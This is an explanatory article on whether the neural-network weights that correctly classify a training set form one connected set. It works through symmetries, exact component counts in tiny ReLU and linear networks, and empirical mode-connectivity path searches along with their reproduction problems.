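# Whether the neural network weights that solve a classification task form one connected set

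## What is the solution set, and what does it mean for it to be connected?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. The architecture fixes the form of the function, and training sets the weights. For a given architecture, a network with N weights is specified by a list of N numbers, which is a point in an N-dimensional space called weight space (or parameter space). Suppose the task is to sort photographs into ten kinds of object. The solution set is the set of points whose networks label every training photograph correctly. Most points in weight space are outside it. The solution set may be connected, meaning that any network in it can be turned into any other by gradually adjusting the weights, without mislabeling a training photograph along the way. Or it may consist of separate pieces, so that any path from one piece to another passes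 through networks that mislabel at least one training photograph.

### Neurons, loss and training error

The simplest networks of interest have one hidden layer of units, called hidden neurons, between the input and the output. Each hidden neuron multiplies every input number by a weight, sums the products, adds its own constant (the bias, which also counts as a weight) and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output layer then takes weighted sums of the hidden neurons' values. Deeper networks have several hidden layers. The width of a layer is its number of neurons.

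A classifier for k classes outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its training error is the fraction of training examples it classifies wrongly, with a tie for the highest score counted as wrong. A slight change in the weights usually leaves the training error unchanged, which gives no information about how to adjust the weights to reduce it. Training algorithms therefore reduce a smooth substitute, the training loss.

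The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. It first converts the scores s₁, …, s_k into probabilities, giving class j the probability exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_k)). The loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so it is 0.01 when p is 99% and 4.6 when p is 1%. The training loss in most experiments is the mean over all P training examples. Since p never quite reaches 1, the training loss never reaches zero, even when the network classifies every training example correctly. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *A priori estimates for classification problems using neural networks*, note that cross-entropy therefore has no minimum and can always be made lower.

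### The solution set and the low-loss set

Write θ for a point in weight space. The solution set is

S = { θ : training error at θ = 0 }.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition, adding that in practice one allows a small threshold. It also notes that the solution set for a whole dataset is the intersection of the solution sets for its parts. Extra training examples can therefore only shrink S, but they can increase the number of separate pieces. For example, two overlapping horseshoes, each in one piece, can intersect in two separate patches.

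Most experiments look at a different object, the low-loss set at a threshold ε:

{ θ : mean training loss at θ ≤ ε }.

How far apart the two sets are depends on ε. If the network gets an example wrong, some other class scores at least as high as the correct one. However many classes there are, the correct class then has probability at most 1/2, so the loss on that example is at least ln 2, about 0.693. A network with mean loss L can therefore be wrong on at most a fraction L / ln 2 of the examples, as E and Wojtowytsch prove. A mean loss of 0.1 allows errors on up to about 14% of the data, or some 7,200 images in a training set of 50,000. To rule out any error, the mean loss has to be below (ln 2)/P, which is about 0.000014 for 50,000 images. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use the same condition in the form of a summed loss below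 ln 2.

These are worst cases, and a network at loss 0.1 may well have no errors. But a network with no errors can also have a high loss. With ten classes, it can classify every example correctly by tiny margins and have a loss close to ln 10, about 2.3. So at the loss thresholds experimenters commonly use, neither the low-loss set nor the zero-error set contains the other.

Raising ε can also increase or decrease the number of pieces in the low-loss set. For example, a loss landscape might have two deep valleys joined by a pass at loss 0.3, and a shallower valley with its floor at 0.2 and its lowest exit at 0.5. At a threshold of 0.1, the low-loss set has two pieces. At 0.25 it has three, because it now includes part of the shallow valley. At 0.4 it has two again, because the deep valleys have merged, and at 0.6 it has one. A claim that solutions are "connected at low loss" therefore means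 little unless it gives the value of ε.

For any loss threshold below (ln 2)/P, the low-loss set has the same number of connected pieces as the solution set S, at least when the last layer is an ordinary weighted sum and nothing penalises large weights. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a constant c > 1 multiplies every score by c. The predictions stay the same, and if they are all correct, the loss falls and approaches zero as c grows. Any path through S can therefore be scaled until the loss is below the threshold everywhere along it. Gradually scaling the original endpoints connects them to the endpoints of the scaled path without raising the loss. So two low-loss points that are connected in S are also connected within the low-loss set.

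### Paths, components and barriers

The word "connected" has an exact meaning here. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, give the standard form: two points x and y of a set are connected in it if there is a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] into the set that starts at x and ends at y. That function is the path. A set is connected if every pair of its points is, and a component is a largest connected piece. (Topologists call this property path-connectedness and have a slightly weaker notion as well.)

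Under this definition, finding one path between two points proves that they are in the same component. Proving that they are in different components requires ruling out every path between them, including paths that go far across weight space, so a failed search for a path is not enough.

The loss barrier measures how much the loss rises along a path that leaves the low-loss set. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis on combining trained networks, defines the barrier for the straight line between points A and B as the highest loss on the line minus the average of the losses at A and B. The same definition applies to a curve.

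Eshima and Yamada's smallest case is a network that takes a single number x as input, has no biases, and fits numerical targets under squared loss. This is a regression problem, so the solution set is the set of exact minima. Each hidden neuron j has an incoming weight u_j and an outgoing weight ω_j. A neuron with positive u_j responds only to positive inputs, and one with negative u_j only to negative inputs. The best fit has one nonzero slope for positive x and another for negative x, so the network needs at least one neuron of each kind.

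With two neurons, each covers one side, and there are two ways to assign them. Moving from one assignment to the other requires each neuron's incoming weight to change sign. When a neuron's weight passes through zero, that neuron contributes nothing, and the other cannot cover both sides without increasing the loss. The set of minima therefore has exactly two components. With three neurons, the extra one can replace another while its weight changes sign, and Eshima and Yamada prove that the set is connected for all widths of three or more.

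### Three claims that go by the same name

Writers use "the solutions are connected" for at least three statements. The first is that the whole solution set, for a given architecture, dataset and threshold, has a single component. The second is that the networks found by training all lie in one component, even if the set has others that training never reaches. The third is that the loss stays low along the straight line segment between two solutions. Researchers call this third property linear mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a trained network with low loss, and they use "mode connectivity" alone when the path may bend.

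If the whole set is connected, the trained networks in it share a component. The converse does not follow, though people often infer it. Path experiments join networks that training produced, so however many succeed, they provide no information about regions that training does not reach. In *Position*, a paper otherwise enthusiastic about the structure of weight space, Wang, Wang and Wang (2026) concede that connectivity is evidence that many trained solutions are not isolated, but does not prove that all the solutions that generalise well form one manifold.

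The solutions that training finds also depend on the training algorithm. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider networks with one hidden ReLU layer and study the zero-loss solutions that satisfy the limits on weight size implicit in a particular algorithm. These solutions need their own theorem because a subset of a connected set may be disconnected. For AdamW and Muon, two widely used algorithms, they prove that each algorithm's set is connected once the network is wide enough. They also construct a narrow network whose zero-loss set has several components, with AdamW ending in one and Muon in another. In that example, an experiment using only AdamW would connect every pair of trained networks but miss the component where Muon ends.

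Requiring the straight line between any two solutions to stay in the solution set is a much stronger condition than connectedness. A horseshoe is connected, for example, but the straight line between its tips leaves it. The same is true of the solution set of the three-neuron network above. One solution has incoming weights (1, −1, 0). Swapping the first two neurons, with both their incoming and outgoing weights, gives another solution with incoming weights (−1, 1, 0). Both fit the data equally well, and a path of exact minima joins them. But halfway along the straight line between them, all three incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. A high barrier on a straight line is therefore no evidence that two solutions lie in separate components.

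### Symmetry: copies of every solution

Swapping neurons is an example of permutation symmetry, which every ordinary layered network has. If the neurons in a hidden layer are reordered and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function from a different point in weight space. Let W₁ hold the incoming weights, with one row per neuron, and W₂ the outgoing weights, with one column per neuron. Reordering replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so applying P before or after it gives the same result, and P and Pᵀ cancel.

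A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, so each solution has n! copies, or fewer if some neurons are identical. Ten neurons give 3,628,800 copies and a hundred give about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷. The counts for separate layers multiply. These copies are separate points, and the symmetry alone doesn't determine whether a path of solutions joins them. If no path does, the number of components can be enormous for a reason unrelated to the task. In the two-neuron example, the two components are the 2! orderings of a single arrangement.

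ReLU networks also have a continuous symmetry. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. Since c can vary smoothly and separately for each neuron, every solution belongs to a continuous family of equivalent solutions with one dimension per hidden neuron. The whole family lies in one connected component, but its members can be arbitrarily far apart, so distance in weight space is a bad measure of how different two networks are.

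Other architectures have other symmetries, which *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists by component. In networks that use the tanh function instead of ReLU, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, which again gives scattered copies. In the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind language models, one block of weights can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if another block compensates. This gives a much larger continuous family than rescaling does.

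*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that permutation, positive rescaling and their combinations are the only transformations of a ReLU network's entire weight space that preserve the network's function, among maps that are "quasianalytic", a strong form of smoothness. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. It applies only to transformations that preserve the function at every point in weight space, and a particular network can have more freedom. For example, if a neuron never fires, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the function. The solution set is larger still, because it also contains networks that compute different functions but give the training examples the same labels.

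### From isolated minima to a single ridge

Researchers long pictured the loss as rugged terrain with many separate pits, some good and some bad, and expected training to get stuck in one of them. Crisostomi traces how this view gave way over roughly a decade to one of connected low-loss regions, and counts permutation among the main reasons solutions had looked isolated. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, attribute the old picture to intuitions from low dimensions. A low point on a two-dimensional map is easily surrounded by higher ground, but isolating one in a space with millions of dimensions requires the loss to rise in every direction. Measurements of curvature around trained networks find a few steep directions and a great many nearly flat ones.

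The opposite picture is a single ridge, with height now representing performance. On this conjecture, the good solutions of a small network may lie on several separate ridges, but only one ridge remains once a network is sufficiently overparameterised, meaning that it has many more weights than it needs to fit the data. The ridge has fewer dimensions than weight space but still very many, and the intuition is that so many level directions will always provide a route between solutions. This argument is incomplete because level directions near each solution don't guarantee that the whole set is connected. For example, two parallel planes in ordinary space have level directions at every point but never meet. The conjecture therefore needs either a proof or an explicit path.

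A connected solution set can still contain networks that work in different ways. Huang and colleagues studied small recurrent networks trained to remember three binary digits, which stored the eight possible memories as eight fixed points of their internal activity. They then changed the weights in small steps along directions in which the loss barely changes, correcting after each step and keeping the loss below 0.01. In one case, the fixed points disappeared, and the final network stored its memories in eight regions within which its activity kept drifting.

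Practical interest in connectedness comes mostly from techniques such as model merging and ensembling, which rely on different claims. Model merging averages the weights of several networks to get one network that can do what all of them do, so the loss must be low along the straight line between them, if necessary after reordering their neurons. An ensemble averages predictions instead of weights, so a curved low-loss path between trained solutions is enough. Drawing the ensemble's members from along that path can provide several networks for little more computation than training one.

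Bayesian methods are the most demanding because they treat the weights as uncertain and try to sample all the settings that fit the data, in proportion to their plausibility. A sampler that moves in small steps cannot easily cross from one component to another, so samples from one component may be mistaken for samples from the whole set. Missing a component matters less if it only repeats a sampled one with the neurons reordered, because it adds no new predictions. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concerns a problem that symmetry creates: any quantity that changes when a neuron is rescaled describes the particular weights chosen, not the function the network has learned.

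## How many pieces does the solution set have in very small networks?

When a network has only a few weights, one can write down its whole solution set and count the components. A convenient first case has a single number x as input, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x)

Weight space is four-dimensional, with incoming weights w₁ and w₂ and outgoing weights a₁ and a₂. The network has one output, f(x), and predicts the positive class when f(x) is above zero and the negative class when it is below. An output of exactly zero counts as an error. The training set has two examples, x = 1 and x = −1, both in the positive class.

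### Two neurons

As in Eshima and Yamada's regression example, each neuron responds only to inputs with the same sign as its incoming weight. Since both examples need a positive output, each neuron has to handle one of them, and both outgoing weights have to be positive. That leaves two possibilities:

- w₁ > 0 and w₂ < 0, with a₁ and a₂ positive
- w₁ < 0 and w₂ > 0, with a₁ and a₂ positive

Each possibility is a connected region, because all four signs stay the same along a straight line between any two of its points. Any path from one region to the other passes through a point where w₁ is zero. At that point only the second neuron can respond, so the network misclassifies at least one example. The solution set therefore has exactly two components, and swapping the two neurons turns one into the other.

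*Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a regression version of this set-up, with the same network and the same two inputs, but requires both outputs to equal exactly 1. Each neuron must then satisfy a·|w| = 1, so the solutions form two curved surfaces inside the two regions above. The same argument shows that these surfaces are not connected to each other, because it requires only that neither output be zero. It therefore also works for two examples with opposite labels. The argument does depend on the network having no output bias. If the network could add a constant to f, a large enough constant would make both outputs positive whatever the other weights were, and the solution set for two positive examples would be connected.

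Li and colleagues take the example as evidence that overparameterisation alone is not enough to connect solutions, and use it to motivate a training method that does not rely on moving through weight space. The network is overparameterised only in the sense that it has four weights and two targets to fit. Li and colleagues also prove a general result about networks with a bias on every hidden neuron and a piecewise-polynomial activation such as ReLU. For almost all targets, any exact solutions form smooth pieces, apart from a lower-dimensional remainder. The dimension of these pieces is the number of weights minus the number of target values. This result describes the set near any one solution but does not determine how many components the set has.

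The barrier between the two components also has an exact height of (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35. With one output f, cross-entropy gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so an example with f = 0 has a loss of ln 2. Every path between the components passes through a point where one example has f = 0, and the mean loss over the two examples there exceeds (ln 2)/2. A path's highest loss can be arbitrarily close to this value if the working neuron's output is first made very large.

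### A third neuron

The network now has a third neuron, whose incoming weight starts at zero. In the path below, all three outgoing weights stay at 1, and each step moves one incoming weight steadily to its new value.

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | f(1) | f(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 takes on the input 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 changes sides | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
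| Neuron 2 changes sides | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 returns to zero | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 can change sides, with w₁ passing through zero, because neuron 3 covers the input 1 during the move. This was impossible with two neurons. Once neuron 1 is on the negative side, neuron 2 can move to the positive side. The path ends with neurons 1 and 2 exchanged, and neither output falls below 1 at any point.

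With three or more neurons, the whole solution set is connected. Starting from any solution, we can raise every negative outgoing weight to zero without lowering any output. Some neuron must then produce a positive output at x = 1, and a different one at x = −1. We can keep these two and shrink the outgoing weights of all the others to zero, then their incoming weights. We can then adjust the two remaining neurons until their incoming weights are 1 and −1 and their outgoing weights are 1. Every solution can reach such a standard form, and the standard forms differ only in which neuron responds to each input. Because at least one neuron is idle, handovers like those in the table connect all the standard forms. This classification task therefore has no solutions at width 1, two components at width 2 and one component from width 3 upwards.

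Eshima and Yamada's July 2026 theorem gives the same counts for squared loss. It covers any dataset of single-number inputs with at least one input on each side of zero and a nonzero best-fitting slope on each side. A network of width 1 cannot achieve the best fit that wider networks reach. From width 3 upwards, the proof follows the same plan as the one above, but the handover has to be more exact because the outputs must stay constant, not just positive. Suppose each positive-side neuron's incoming weight is multiplied by its outgoing weight, and these products must add up to A. As s goes from 0 to 1, the working neuron gets incoming weight √(1−s) and outgoing weight A√(1−s), while the idle one gets √s and A√s. The two products are A(1−s) and As, which always add up to A.

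### Components that are not copies of each other

Disconnection can have causes other than permutation symmetry. In the examples so far, the components are reorderings of one another, but this is not true of all the components for the narrow network that Zhang and colleagues built to separate AdamW from Muon.

The network has two hidden neurons and takes d numbers as input. The 2d training inputs form d opposite pairs, A₁ and −A₁ through A_d and −A_d, where the vectors A₁, …, A_d are linearly independent. Every target is positive. A neuron can respond to only one member of each pair, so each neuron must respond to a different member. This allows 2^d assignments of inputs to neurons. To change the assignment within a pair, the first neuron has to pass through a point where it responds to neither member, and there one of the two inputs gets an output of zero instead of its positive target.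 The solution set therefore has 2^d components. Swapping the neurons reverses the assignment in every pair, which leaves 2^(d−1) components after discounting permutations. One pair gives the original example, with two components that are copies of each other. Ten pairs give 1,024 components, of which 512 are different even after reordering the neurons.

Zhang and colleagues prove this for exact targets, and the count is the same for classification. For a given choice, the network classifies every input correctly exactly when both outgoing weights are positive and each neuron responds to the inputs assigned to it. Each condition fixes the sign of a weight or of a weighted sum of the inputs, so if two networks meet the conditions, every network on the straight line between them does too. Each choice therefore gives one connected region.

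With d = 2, the difference between the components is easy to see. Let the four inputs be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each with a target of exactly 1. There are four components but only two functions that fit:

f(x) = |x₁ + x₂| and f(x) = |x₁ − x₂|

Both equal 1 on all four training inputs, but on the new input (1, 1), the first gives 2 and the second gives 0. Reordering the neurons therefore cannot turn one into the other.

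A third neuron joins even these. In the following path all outgoing weights are 1, and the incoming weights move in straight lines from each row to the next:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | \|x₁ + x₂\| |
| (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 1) | ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | \|x₁ − x₂\| |

All four training outputs stay at exactly 1 along the path, while the output for (1, 1) falls from 2 to 0. The same two moves work for any number of pairs, so one extra neuron is enough to join all 2^d arrangements. This does not prove that the three-neuron solution set is connected, because a wider network may have new solutions that the path doesn't reach.

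The barriers between components in the two-neuron network are fairly low. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with targets of 1 and a loss of half the summed squared errors, any path between the AdamW and Muon components reaches a loss of at least 1/2, which is the loss from a single output being 0 instead of 1. For classification, the corresponding minimum is a mean cross-entropy of (ln 2)/(2d), or about 0.035 for ten pairs. A path can stay just above this minimum by making all the other outputs large and changing one pair at a time. So at a mean-loss threshold of 0.1, which is low by the standards of many experiments, paths join all 1,024 components of the exact solution set.

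### Adding a penalty on large weights

Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, called weight decay or ℓ2-regularisation. In its simplest form, it adds (β/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The set of weights that minimise this total is much smaller than the solution set. Rescaling a neuron now changes the total, so only the point with the smallest penalty in each rescaling family can be a minimiser.

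In the single-input case of Eshima and Yamada, the penalty forces each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to have the same size. If the penalty is weak enough for both slopes to stay nonzero, the two components at width 2 shrink to two points, and at width 3 their formula gives a single closed ring. The ring passes through the six ways of assigning the two slopes to separate neurons among the three. Along each of its six arcs, one neuron transfers its slope to the unused neuron. Exchanging two neurons takes three such transfers, or half the ring. The penalty leaves the critical width at three but, for wide networks with m neurons, reduces the dimension of the set of minima from 2m − 2 to m − 2.

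More complicated data can lead to several critical widths. In *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2025) analyse networks with one hidden ReLU layer, one output and any number of inputs. A ReLU neuron is linear in its weights as long as it responds to the same training examples. They therefore give each possible list of examples a neuron could respond to its own weight vectors, which turns training into a convex problem, whose minima always form a connected set. Using a companion optimisation problem, the dual, they show that for each list and each sign of the outgoing weight, an optimal neuron's incoming weights can point in at most one direction. Optimal networks therefore differ only in how much they use each permitted direction, and the possible amounts form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions.

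The solution set can be disconnected because the number of neurons is limited. A network with m neurons can use at most m of the directions at once, so it can reach only part of the polytope, and that part may be in several separate pieces.

Two numbers govern what happens as the width grows. Consider the optimal networks with no redundancy, meaning that no neuron's outputs on the training data are a linear combination of the other neurons' outputs. Let m\* be the number of working neurons in the smallest such network and M\* the number in the largest, and let n be the number of training examples. Kim and colleagues prove the following sequence, which they call a staircase:

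| Width m | Set of optimal weights |
|---|---|
| m\* | Finitely many separate points |
| m\* + 1 or more | A path joins at least some pairs of solutions |
| M\* | At least one solution is still isolated |
| M\* + 1 or more | No isolated solutions, and each is connected to its own reorderings |
| The smaller of m\* + M\* and n + 1, or more | Connected |

Between the last two steps, a path of solutions connects every solution to the reorderings of its neurons, but the set may still be disconnected. This is a second sense in which permutations are only part of the explanation.

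Their toy example has inputs −√3 and √3, a target of 1 for each, a penalty that also covers the biases, and β = 0.1. Because of the penalty, the best output on both examples is 0.95. One neuron can produce this output with a flat function that uses only its bias. Two neurons can also produce it, at the same penalized loss, with a valley-shaped function that drops to 0.475 between the inputs. At width 1, the flat network is the only optimum, so the set is a single point. At width 2, their formulas give three components: an arc on which two neurons together produce the flat function, and two isolated points, one for each ordering of the valley network's neurons. At width 3, the set is connected, and the flat function can deform gradually into the valley without changing the penalized loss.

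The number of components therefore goes from one to three and back to one as the network widens. Adding a neuron can disconnect the solution set by introducing new solutions that no path within the set joins to the others. Adding more neurons can then create those paths.

The staircase holds for every strictly convex loss, including squared loss and two-class cross-entropy. Its extension to classification is limited because it describes the minimisers of the penalised loss, rather than the set of all networks that make no errors. With a strong penalty, the minimisers may misclassify some training examples.

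### Linear networks and skip connections

Components are also easy to count in linear networks, which have no ReLU and simply multiply the input by one weight matrix after another. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, count them under squared loss. They take l layers of h × h matrices, with h training examples arranged as an invertible matrix X and their targets as an invertible matrix Y. A perfect fit requires

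W_l ⋯ W₂W₁X = Y

Since Y is invertible, every weight matrix must be invertible too. The first l − 1 can be any invertible matrices, and the equation then determines the last.

The invertible matrices form two components, one with positive determinant and one with negative determinant, because any path between them must pass through a matrix with determinant zero, which is not invertible. Each of the l − 1 free matrices can lie in either component, so the solution set has 2^(l−1) components. Zhao and colleagues derive this count from symmetry. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers doesn't change the network's function, and in this setting such transformations can turn any solution into any other. The solution set therefore has the same shape as the group of transformations.

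When h is at least 2, reordering the neurons within each hidden layer can move any solution into the same component as any other solution, because swapping two neurons multiplies a determinant by −1.

The number of components does not depend on h. This is compatible with the effect of the third ReLU neuron because h is also the number of inputs, outputs and training examples here, so increasing it makes the task larger along with the network. If only the hidden layer grows, the number of components changes. With one input and one hidden neuron, the condition aw = 1 gives the two branches of a hyperbola. With two hidden neurons, it becomes a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ = 1. Setting both (a₁, a₂) and (w₁, w₂) to (cos t, sin t) satisfies this for every t, since cos²t + sin²t = 1. As t goes from 0 to π, the first neuron's weights go from 1 and 1 to −1 and −1, so this path joins the two old branches.

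Zhao and colleagues also examine a skip connection, a link that adds the input of one or more layers to their output. Their example has three layers with one weight each. Without a skip connection, fitting a target of 1 at x = 1 requires w₃w₂w₁ = 1. The first two weights can be any nonzero numbers and they determine the third, so the solutions correspond to the plane of w₁ and w₂ with its axes removed, which has four pieces. With a skip connection around the first two layers, the condition becomes w₃(w₂w₁ + 1) = 1, which excludes only the pairs of w₁ and w₂ whose product is −1. These pairs form a hyperbola whose two branches divide the plane into three pieces, so the skip connection reduces the number of pieces from four to three. Each layer has only one neuron, so permutations don't affect either count.

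These counts for networks with one weight per layer also hold for classification. If the network only has to give x = 1 a positive output, the solution set still has four components without the skip connection and three with it.

The general formula for linear networks does not carry over to classification. In a network with two layers of 2 × 2 matrices and two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), from different classes, the weights that fit the targets (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly form two components, as the formula predicts. Correct classification only requires the correct class to have the higher score. A single hidden neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ can achieve this, with an outgoing weight of 1 to the first class and −1 to the second. The other hidden neuron is then unused, so its incoming weights can change freely, and the determinant of the first matrix can pass through zero without causing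 an error. Gradually mixing the two hidden neurons can turn any solution into a network of this kind, so the set of weights that classify correctly has one component.

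## Can separately trained networks be joined by a path of low loss?

Networks in practical use have too many weights for researchers to count the components of their solution sets. Researchers instead train two networks from different random starting weights and search for a path of low loss between them. If the loss stays below some threshold along the whole path, the two networks lie in the same component of the set of weights with loss below that threshold. Most of this work uses the small image datasets MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs of ten kinds of object. On CIFAR-10, an untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 and a well-trained one about 0.01.

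### A string of networks

Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, search for a path recursively:

1. Choose a loss threshold L₀ and train two networks, from different random weights, until both are below it.
2. Measure the loss along the straight line between them. If it stays below L₀, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the network at the midpoint of the line, or at a peak of the loss, and train it until it is below L₀ too.
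4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each of the two new line segments, until every segment stays below L₀.

The result is a chain of straight segments, with a trained network (a "bead") at each joint. Training can move a new bead anywhere, so the new segments may be no easier to fix than the one they replace. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the depth of the recursion. In practice, the number of new beads levelled off and then fell, at least down to some critical threshold.

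Freeman and Bruna tried the method on small networks fitting quadratic and cubic curves, on convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on a recurrent network predicting the next word in a text. In every setting, they joined the pairs of networks they tried. As the threshold fell, the paths needed more beads and became longer relative to the straight-line distance. On MNIST the paths stayed nearly straight even for networks close to the best accuracy of the time, while on CIFAR-10 they were already strongly curved at a test accuracy of 80%. Freeman and Bruna measured loss on held-out test data, so their results describe the set of weights with low test loss, which may differ from the set with low training loss.

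### Training a curve

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, fix the general shape of the path in advance and train the rest. One of their shapes is a Bezier curve between trained networks A and B:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²B

As t goes from 0 to 1, φ(t) moves from A to B, bending towards a third point θ. Training adjusts only θ. Each step picks a random t, computes the gradient of the loss at φ(t), and moves θ to reduce the loss there. A polygonal chain is trained the same way but consists of straight segments, in the simplest case one from A to θ and one from θ to B. In both cases θ has as many numbers as the network has weights, so finding the path is much like training a third network. The procedure minimises the average loss along the curve, so the loss can still have a narrow peak somewhere along it.

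Garipov and colleagues joined networks of several convolutional designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The designs included VGG, a plain stack of layers, and ResNet, which has skip connections. In a later comparison of methods, *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.022 as the highest training loss on their CIFAR-10 paths.

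### The nudged elastic band

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, looked for the path whose highest loss is as low as possible. They adapted a method from molecular physics that starts with intermediate networks, called pivots, spaced along the straight line between A and B. Imaginary springs connect neighbouring pivots.

If every pivot simply moved downhill, the pivots would slide off the barrier towards the two ends, leaving the highest part of the path unsampled. Stiff springs would hold them in place, but would also pull the chain straight, over higher ground. The nudged elastic band avoids both problems by letting the loss push a pivot only sideways and the springs act only along the path. If τ is the direction of the path at a pivot, written as a vector of length 1, the pivot moves along

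−(∇L − (∇L·τ)τ)

which is the downhill direction with its component along the path removed. Draxler and colleagues found no spring stiffness that worked everywhere, so they dropped the springs and re-spaced the pivots evenly at each step.

Their automated version, AutoNEB, runs in 14 rounds. After each round, it measures the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbouring pivots and inserts new pivots where the loss is well above a linear interpolation between the losses at the two pivots. In a typical run on a 20-layer ResNet, the first four rounds cut the highest loss on the path by a factor of five, and lowering the learning rate then halved it.

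AutoNEB can still return a bad path, but a detour through another network can often replace it. If the path from A to B peaks at a loss of 0.05 and the path from B to C peaks at 0.03, joining them gives a path from A to C that peaks at 0.05. Ten networks form 45 pairs, but a tree of nine good paths is therefore enough to connect them all. Draxler and colleagues repeatedly removed the worst path from such a tree and searched for a better one.

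Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks for each architecture on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including ResNets with 20 to 56 layers. The endpoints were distinct, since for the ResNets and the similar DenseNets, the sets of test images that two networks misclassified overlapped by at most 70%. On the final paths, the training and test losses stayed close to their values at the endpoints, while the test error rose slightly. Tian and colleagues cite 0.0324, on a ResNet20 path, as the highest training loss reported for CIFAR-10. Draxler and colleagues conjectured that the weights with loss below a certain low value form a single connected component.

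They also describe an earlier result similar to the third-neuron effect in tiny networks. In 2016, Ballard and colleagues applied the elastic band to a network with one hidden layer and found high barriers when it had three hidden neurons. The barriers disappeared when they added more neurons.

Later work extended the paths into higher-dimensional regions. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, joined many trained networks with low-loss simplexes, which are triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes a "tunnel" of further low-loss directions around a path. *Low-loss connection of weight vectors* (2020) points out that numerical searches show that a path exists without explaining why, and compares constructions that derive a path from the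 form of the network or from assumptions about its trained weights.

### What happened when others reran the searches

Tian and colleagues ran Draxler and colleagues' code four times on ResNet20 with the code's original settings. The highest training losses on the four paths were 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65. With the code's faster settings, they ranged from 1.24 to 4.2, and some were higher than an untrained network's loss. Even in the best run with the original settings, the highest loss was about sixteen times that on the worst published path. The comparison is not exact, because each rerun was a single search, whereas the published figures describe the paths left after detours had replaced the worst ones.

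Tian and colleagues found a more basic problem with the trained curves. A default random seed in Garipov and colleagues' released script had made the endpoints close together in weight space instead of independent. When they used the method on independent VGG16 networks, the loss on the path exceeded 1.15. The 0.022 figure is therefore weak evidence about networks trained from separate random starts. Garipov and colleagues also reported a path between two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but both networks were fine-tuned from the same pretrained network.

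### Moving one layer at a time

Tian and colleagues' own method, Low-Loss Path Finding, walks from one trained network P towards another, D, and repairs the damage after every step. Each round has four parts:

1. **Move.** Shift the weights of the selected layers slightly towards their values in D, typically by about a thousandth of the remaining difference.
2. **Restore the variance.** Rescale each layer's weights so that they are as spread out as they were in P.
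3. **Retrain.** Train for a limited number of steps until the loss falls below a set limit.
4. **Restore the variance again.** The result is the next point on the path.

The rescaling is necessary because averaging uncorrelated weights shrinks them, and networks with shrunken weights are harder to retrain. If corresponding weights in P and D are uncorrelated and have the same variance v, then a mixture of (1 − s) parts P and s parts D has variance ((1 − s)² + s²)v, which falls to v/2 halfway along. To correct a layer whose variance has fallen to σ², the method multiplies each weight's deviation from the layer's mean by √(v/σ²). Since the mean is close to zero, this keeps the layer's weights close to the surface of a sphere centered on the origin as they move.

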